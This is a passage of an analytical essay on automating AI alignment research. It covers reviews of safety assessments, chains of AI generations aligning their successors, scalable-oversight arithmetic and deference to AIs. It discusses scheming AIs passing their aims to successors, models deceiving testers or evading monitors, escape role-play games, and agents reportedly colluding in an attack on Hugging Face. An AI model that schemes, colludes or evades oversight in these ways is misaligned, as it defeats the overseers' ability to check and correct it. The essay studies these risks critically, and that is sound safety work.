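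An agent could reduce the problem by choosing a few key papers for people to read, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead that an agent could produce a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. Developers could score these studies by how well another agent that has read only them predicts the conclusions of the original research. People would then have less to check and fewer dependencies to track. This would not remove an error that runs through all the original research, because new studies that summarize it well would reproduce the error.

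The two remedies also depend on each other. Developers could test whether training on easier tasks has worked if they had reliable oversight of the harder ones. Without that, they would need a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result, and nobody has one yet.

### Leike's replies

Pfau put much of this argument to Leike in a comment on *Alignment is not solved*. He wrote that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. A field that relied on one model, or a few closely related ones, would lose this protection. He added that all research involves fuzzy judgements that can't be checked separately. Even writing code for an experiment requires dozens of them, such as deciding what to plot and which patterns to point out.

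Leike agreed that shared errors were a concern. But he expected a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. If the agents kept making the same mistake, people would notice and could instruct them to avoid it. This is a good answer for mistakes people can recognise, but it doesn't help with a false assumption they share with the agents, or with an error in a result nobody thought important enough to review.

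He also thought most fuzzy judgements don't matter very much. A badly chosen plot might waste an afternoon. But small errors become dangerous when they all bias the result in the same direction, as they might if agents had learned that people like good news. If 20 choices each reduced the estimated risk by 10%, together they would reduce it by 88%.

Leike conceded that getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weak points, and that there had been little progress. His team had devoted much of its 2025 scalable oversight research to hard fuzzy tasks. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve.

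He proposes several ways to work around the weakness. Agents could try many ideas even if an experienced researcher would dismiss most of them, and people could filter the findings. Agents could also repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition protects well against chance results, but like the ninety extra studies in the table, it does not correct a mistaken assumption that all the experiments share.

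Pfau also worried about agents whose judgement has moved beyond what people can teach. Leike answered that an automated researcher at human level needs little more than human judgement, which developers can teach it with examples from alignment researchers. Pfau replied that an agent doing many papers' worth of work in a week will develop its own sense of what is worth pursuing, as experienced scientists do, and may be unable to explain it. People would then have to either follow the agent's choices without understanding them or give up much of its speed.

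Another objection is that people who know some AI research is bad, but can't tell which parts, will give all of it less weight. A million AI papers might then influence them only as much as a few thousand human ones, and unreliable research would waste effort without creating false confidence. Careful reviewers may well do this. But participants in Recchia and colleagues' second study grew more confident in wrong answers after checking them, and a company in a race has a strong reason to accept a favourable result.

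### What to look for in an actual assessment

AI companies already publish safety assessments that reviewers can check for these problems. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". It believed the model had no dangerous coherent goals and was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. The belief about deception deserves the most scrutiny, because a model that could fool its testers would make many of the other results look good.

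Several claims in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report similarly rely on the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence of safety, which is reasonable only if the company's models can't deliberately evade oversight. A reviewer should look for such an assumption, consider what the rating would be without it, and look for independent evidence for it. One useful test for deception is to train models to hide bad aims and measure how often the company's usual audits catch them.

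A safety assessment can also mislead if its conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence. Anthropic argued in February that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed this argument and found that the published version did not adequately support the rating. Readers therefore had less reason to believe the rating than its wording suggested, although this doesn't mean the risk was high. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report.

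Reviewers should also ask what an assessment leaves out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic's February report missed. For eleven months, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs that could have revealed the problem. Anthropic later found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low and said similar unknown problems were now more likely. The failure concerned misuse rather than alignment, but it shows that one cause can disable both a safeguard and the means of checking it.

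A good assessment allows for the possibility that it is wrong. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from very low to low after a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Ord and colleagues' formula implies this kind of adjustment.

Who reviews an assessment also matters. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and had it review the draft August report. In 24 minutes, the model produced several useful criticisms, including that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that some tests had leaked into the training data. But a Claude model may share the blind spots of the Claude models under assessment, so its review can't replace an outside one. According to The Next Web, the trust that can demand an outside audit of these reports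 had not yet asked for one.

As AI does more of the underlying research, reviewers will need to know how often the whole process misses errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with its own AI help, tries to find them. A company that had done this could report what share of the hidden errors the second team caught, and reviewers could compare that share with the confidence of the final rating.

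### Where false confidence does harm

The same evidence should be less reassuring in a world where alignment is harder. Suppose that before any studies, the next system has a 5% chance of being unsafe in an easy world, 50% in a middle world and 95% in a hard world. After ten favourable studies that share the assumption from the earlier example, the chance falls to 0.5% in the easy world, 9% in the middle world and 66% in the hard world. A system in the hard world would get ten favourable results only about 15% of the time, but developers who don't know how hard alignment is would have little reason to suspect from these results that they were in the hard world. They might take the results as a sign that alignment is easy.

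Whether AI help does harm depends on what developers would have done without the misleading assessment. In easy worlds, the system is usually safe, so a bad argument for deploying it usually leads to the right decision. In middle worlds, false confidence can end research that would have succeeded, with or without AI help. In hard worlds, a misleading assessment could remove a company's reason not to deploy. It would make no difference to a company that was going to deploy the system anyway, and would do the most harm to companies that are cautious enough to wait for good evidence but can't tell that they don't have it.

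## Whether each AI generation can align the next

A correct safety assessment covers only one system, but the plan depends on a series of systems, each helping to align a more capable successor. Each time one AI hands the research on to the next, people become less able to check the result.

### The case for small steps

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes the optimistic case in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As the essay presents it, the book argues that training can't show what an AI will do once it is far more powerful and has options it never had before. The essay answers that this leap can be made in small steps. People align an AI that is roughly their equal, it builds a successor only slightly more capable than itself, and so on, so no system ever has to align one vastly smarter. The work gets harder to check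 as AIs become more capable, but they also put more labour into checking it, so the problem doesn't obviously get harder along the way.

The first AI only has to follow instructions reliably on research projects that would take an expert about 12 months, so it doesn't have to be perfectly trustworthy either. Developers could then ask it to build an AI they can trust with 24-month projects, and ask that AI to build one they can trust in other fields, such as diplomacy. The essay calls this a "basin of instruction following", in which partial alignment leads to better alignment.

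This works only if building a trustworthy AI for 24-month projects is itself a 12-month project. The essay suggests that many copies of the weaker AI could work together to grade one long project. The weaker AI could also test the stronger one on questions whose answers only the weaker AI has, such as forecasts of events that have already happened. As with Carlsmith's experiments, good behaviour on such questions would still have to carry over to questions without known answers.

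Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that an AI able to solve the problem would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that people couldn't trust such an AI before solving alignment. The essay disputes the first part. It argues that thousands of AIs that can each do a one-year project might together be smarter than any genius, but that a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would not suddenly want to take over. The essay concedes that the first AIs might scheme by default.

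A commenter asked how people would oversee an AI that judges whether a change makes another AI more obedient. The essay's author answered that if superintelligences were building Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that capture a star's energy, people couldn't check the work, but a slightly weaker superintelligence could. The weaker one would have to be aligned, which depends on the system that oversaw it, and so on back to an AI that people aligned themselves.

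The argument has the form of a proof by induction. It holds only if the first AI is aligned and every aligned AI produces an aligned successor.

### Where the chain could break

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, doesn't think AI as capable as top researchers is likely to arrive within a few years and resemble present models. If it did, he thinks aligning the first such AI would be fairly easy, but a later one would be able to build its successor and unable to align it.

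His reason is that progress on alignment is harder to verify than progress on capabilities, and the difference grows as AI gets smarter. People could test whether a system is superintelligent by asking it to make a trillion dollars, since even faking the result would take enormous ability. To test whether it is aligned, they would have to distinguish an AI that is deceiving them from one that isn't, which is harder when the AI is smarter and better at deception. More computing power for alignment doesn't solve this if nobody can recognise good alignment research.

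Gao qualifies the contrast by noting that developers also struggle to measure capabilities from one model to the next, because models do well on benchmarks without being as able as their scores suggest. Gao adds that people might find a property that guarantees alignment and is easier to verify, even if it is harder to achieve. Developers could then put more resources into alignment to make up for the added difficulty.

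A break in the chain isn't necessarily a disaster, because a trustworthy AI that knew it couldn't align its successor could tell people to stop. The danger is that the AI wrongly believes it has succeeded, or that its developer can't delay. Gao's argument is most worrying where errors are hard to notice, which is also where the small-steps argument relies most on the AI's own judgement.

The chain is also more likely to break if the capability gap between generations grows. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who according to Transformer quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, thinks the gap will stay small. He points out that a new model is less capable than its predecessor for most of its training, so the older model can help to instil good values early. Hubinger called this the main hope and gave it a reasonable chance of working, but he thought capabilities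 grow exponentially, so the gap widens with each new model.

Another participant replied that this depends on the units. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially, but scores based on how often one model beats another have risen roughly linearly. Neither measure shows how much harder it is to check the next model's work, which is what matters for a hand-over.

### The arithmetic of repeated hand-overs

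If every hand-over succeeds with probability *r* and failures are independent, a chain of *n* hand-overs succeeds with probability *rⁿ*. The table below applies this to ten hand-overs and adds cases where reliability changes or failures are related. The numbers are illustrations, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Reliability of each hand-over | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
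| 97% | 74% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% at first, with the risk of failure rising by one percentage point each time | 57% |
| 90% at first, with the risk of failure halving each time | 81% |
| 97%, but all ten succeed or fail together | 97% |

So a method that works nine times out of ten would usually fail somewhere in the chain. But if each AI is much better at alignment than the one before, most of the risk comes from the first few hand-overs. And if all the hand-overs depend on the same fact, such as whether one training method works at every level of capability, the chain is no riskier than its first step.

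Smaller steps between AI generations make each step safer but add more chances to fail. When the risk per step is small, replacing each step with two helps only if it cuts that risk to about half or less. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by modeling oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable AI trying to defeat it. They measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

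In a simple version of their model, both players' skill at the game rises in step with their general ability. Let *g* be the total gap in ability that the chain has to cross and *a* the overseer's advantage in the game when the two are equally able. Then

*P(all n steps succeed) = [1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))]ⁿ.*

For a gap of 800 points, this gives the following results.

| Number of steps | Success if an equally able overseer wins 91% of the time | Success if an equally able overseer wins 99% of the time |
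|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 33% | 88% |
| 10 | 23% | 85% |

Small steps help a lot, but only up to a point, because some risk remains even when the overseer is as able as the AI it oversees. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, a single step is best, but it succeeds only 1% of the time.

Engels and colleagues also had language models play four such games and used the results to estimate how well a chain would work. With a 400-point gap and the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 9.4% for preventing an AI's escape in a role-play, 10.0% for finding malicious changes in code, and 13.5% for identifying the hidden killer in the party game Mafia. It was 51.7% for judging debates, where guessing would be right half the time. The games were simple, the models were early, and the researchers told the overseen model to defeat its overseer. A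 successor that isn't scheming should be much easier to oversee. Still, the estimates show that a chain can't be expected to work just because each step is small.

### Flaws that pass from one AI to the next

Under the formula *rⁿ*, one failure ruins the chain, but an AI might repair a flaw it inherited. Suppose each hand-over has a 3% chance of introducing a flaw into a sound system and a 50% chance of removing an existing flaw. After ten hand-overs, the chance that the latest AI is sound is 94%, compared with 74% without repairs. This assumes that no flawed AI causes a catastrophe in the meantime.

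Whether later AIs repair a flaw depends on the kind of flaw. An AI that is careless in its statistics has no reason to keep its successors careless, but a scheming AI has a reason to pass on its aims. Hubinger worries most about the scheming AI because it doesn't need to be able to take over the world itself. It only needs to align its successor to itself instead of to people, and can leave the takeover to later, more capable systems.

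Flaws can also spread without any AI intending it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except digits and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They repeated this until they had ten generations, in three separate lineages. When asked to choose an animal, the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, while the first generation, trained to prefer owls, always did. The second generation mentioned them 56% of the time and the tenth 21% of the time, although no generation after the first was trained on text about owls.

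When the researchers removed the standard instructions used in training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls. Its internal activity still showed a shift towards that of the owl-loving models. Adding this shift to the original model made it mention owls, even without the instructions. A test of behaviour alone could therefore have missed a trait that was still there.

Developers should be cautious about generalizing from this experiment. The trait was harmless and grew weaker, and every generation started from a copy of the same small model, whereas a real successor may be a new, larger one. Vo and colleagues also chose two of the three lineages because their first models produced plenty of usable data. But the experiment shows that filtering what one AI passes to the next may not remove its flaws.

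### When people stop checking

Early in the chain, people can look for such flaws themselves. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Greenblatt describes how this checking would end with people deferring to AIs, which means letting them do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage other risks and make the strategic decisions. This is close to what Carlsmith calls hand-off.

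People would probably come to defer to AIs gradually. They might at first rely on AI for some research while still making the strategic choices themselves. As AIs get faster and more capable, each wait for a human decision holds up more work, and a developer that insists on checking everything falls behind its rivals. Deference is complete when people trust the AIs with everything and could no longer stop them if that trust proved mistaken.

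Greenblatt recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. Such AIs are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee during training. Waiting for faster ones would gain little, since AIs at the level of top experts might already work more than 30 times as fast as people. These AIs could then spend a long time considering whether to hand over to something more capable.

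The minimum is still demanding. The AIs need to be able to do AI research by themselves, foresee safety problems, do good conceptual work and make sound decisions with little feedback. They also need the right dispositions:

- They are not scheming, and they accept correction and shutdown by the people in charge.
- They make an honest effort even on large, vague tasks that nobody can check.
- They seek the truth and don't talk one another into delusions.
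- They stay this way through the equivalent of decades of human work, with perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies working in parallel.

Greenblatt thinks the judgement of thoughtful human experts would be good enough, even though they disagree widely. Poor choices might make the work several times slower, but evidence would resolve much of their disagreement.

He hopes for a self-correcting process, like the one in the small-steps essay. In a "Basin of Good Deference", each generation of AIs makes the next more aligned, wiser and more capable. Staying in the basin takes extra effort, which he calls a tax. If making AIs more capable takes 100 units of research and keeping them trustworthy takes another 50, the tax is 50%. It could be negligible or more than 1,000%. To have time for the extra work, a developer needs either a large enough lead over its rivals or AIs that can help it get more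 time, for instance by helping to arrange an international agreement.

Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance that the AIs manage the risks at over 90%, given a good start and a lead of about a month. If that involved ten independent hand-overs, each would have to be about 99% reliable. But the estimate leaves out much of the difficulty, because it applies only once people have AIs that deserve their trust. His essay mostly assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming and anything else that would make tests of behaviour very misleading. If the chance of a good start were 60%, the overall chance would be about 54%.

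Developers also can't directly test how AIs will behave on work that nobody can check, at a scale they can't try even once. They have to predict this behavior, though it is what they most need to know. Greenblatt expects this to be a mess if they have only a few months, and would much prefer that they have years. He also warns that a developer running out of time might defer to AIs when doing so is extremely risky but still looks better than the alternatives.

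### Whether present success carries over

Hubinger and Leike both attribute much of alignment's current success to people's ability to check what models do. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger explains that when people can read a record of a model's actions and see what is wrong, they can try a fix and check again. The misbehaviour that developers have found so far was also easy to recognise, since models often stated their bad intentions in their written reasoning. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that once people can't follow the work, developers will be trying to improve a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust.

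Developers would then need what Hubinger calls "one-shotting" alignment, which means designing a training process they can trust to produce an aligned model even though they can't reliably check the result. Every hand-over from one AI generation to the next requires this once people stop checking. Hubinger expects the best evidence for such a process to come from trying it on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned.

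Hubinger supports automating alignment research but gives four reasons why people still have to work on the hard problems themselves.

1. Automation is gradual, so people may still be doing much of the research when the hard problems arrive.
2. Aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of those problems first.
3. People who haven't worked on a problem won't know what to ask of the AI or how to tell whether it is doing well.
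4. The AI may need more time than a race allows.

In reply to the worry about superintelligence, Leike argues that if people could work out how to align one, a human-level AI researcher could too. This is a good reason for hope in middle worlds, but it assumes that the AI has enough time and is honestly trying. It also applies only to the first AI in the chain, whose work people in the same field can understand.

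The computer scientist Boaz Barak rejects the idea that alignment is already good enough that "the AIs can take it from here". In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he argues that developers need ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, instruction-following and monitoring, including monitoring of large groups of agents. He expects this to take many rounds of experiments, not one clever idea that an AI might supply. AI can help with the experiments, but companies will meanwhile deploy it where mistakes matter more, including in capability research, so he thinks people can't wait for AI to solve the problem.

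Someone who favours small steps could accept all of this and have AIs run the many rounds of experiments. Barak's point about timing is harder to answer, because the AIs doing the research are part of the deployment he worries about.

He is more optimistic than Hubinger in one respect. He thinks AI has arguably already passed the level at which people can supervise it reliably, yet alignment kept improving because models can monitor other models. This works as long as the models don't scheme or collude, and in March 2026 he saw no very significant signs of either. Four months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents colluded in the attack on Hugging Face, so AI monitors now look less reliable for later hand-overs than they did in March.

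### Dickens's case against the whole approach

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, thinks rejecting the plan requires no detailed argument. In *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, he says that companies face a problem so hard that they don't expect to solve it themselves, that they intend to solve it by a method nobody has ever used, and that failure could kill everyone. He thinks people shouldn't attempt a project like that. He compares the companies to a space agency that has only wooden rockets and doesn't know how to make metal, but reports good progress because it has switched from maple to oak.

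In *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, he also doubts that companies will spend their resources on alignment when the time comes. Greenblatt's tax makes this a serious worry, because a company that refuses to accept the tax leaves the basin even if its AIs are capable of staying there.

Dickens himself gives the best reply to his main argument. A company could admit that its plan may well kill everyone but say that a competitor would otherwise build superintelligence with even worse methods. He still thinks this is wrong, but he respects it more than a plan that presents the risk as acceptable. Companies that hide the danger make it harder for everyone to agree to slow down, which makes the dangerous plan look necessary. Pachocki's warning about scaling at full speed has since brought OpenAI closer to admitting how dangerous its plan is.

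The small-steps argument weakens the comparison with rockets, because developers can learn from each AI before they build the next, just as rocket builders could stop using wood after the first fire. But developers can learn this way only while failures are visible and people survive them.

More importantly, Dickens compares the plan with not building superintelligence, whereas the added probability is conditional on continued AI development. Building superintelligence this way could be reckless, as he argues, and AI help could still make success more likely if companies go ahead. His argument counts against AI help itself only if the prospect of that help leads people to go ahead when they would otherwise have stopped.

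### What a first success says about middle worlds

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith treats every move into a new kind of dangerous situation as a separate attempt that has to work the first time. But he regards a first success as meaningful evidence for the approach, and the resulting safe AI can help with the next attempt.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often developers would get a trustworthy AI researcher in each kind of world. Suppose they would in 95% of easy worlds, 70% of middle worlds and 30% of hard ones. A success then raises the probability of an easy world from the earlier 0.40 to 0.54, lowers that of a hard world from 0.25 to 0.11, and leaves that of a middle world at 0.35. This is good news, but it is almost no evidence about whether people will need the AI's help.

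It also does not show that the help will be enough to reach the earlier example's 0.55 chance of success in middle worlds. If developers get a trustworthy AI researcher in 70% of these worlds, and people have their usual 20% chance in the others, then the chain has to succeed 70% of the time once it has started. With ten independent hand-overs, each has to be about 96.5% reliable. If each is 90% reliable, the chance of success in middle worlds is only 0.30. At 85%, it is about 0.20, the same as without AI help.

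Developers can learn more by rehearsing hand-overs while people can still check the result. Anthropic's experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved the alignment of an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 was a small rehearsal, although people had chosen the faults and the audit. In a harder rehearsal, a model would align its successor without access to the final audit, and that successor would then align a third model. If the third model did as well as the second, the result would be some evidence, which success with a single AI cannot provide, that reliability holds up from one generation to the next.
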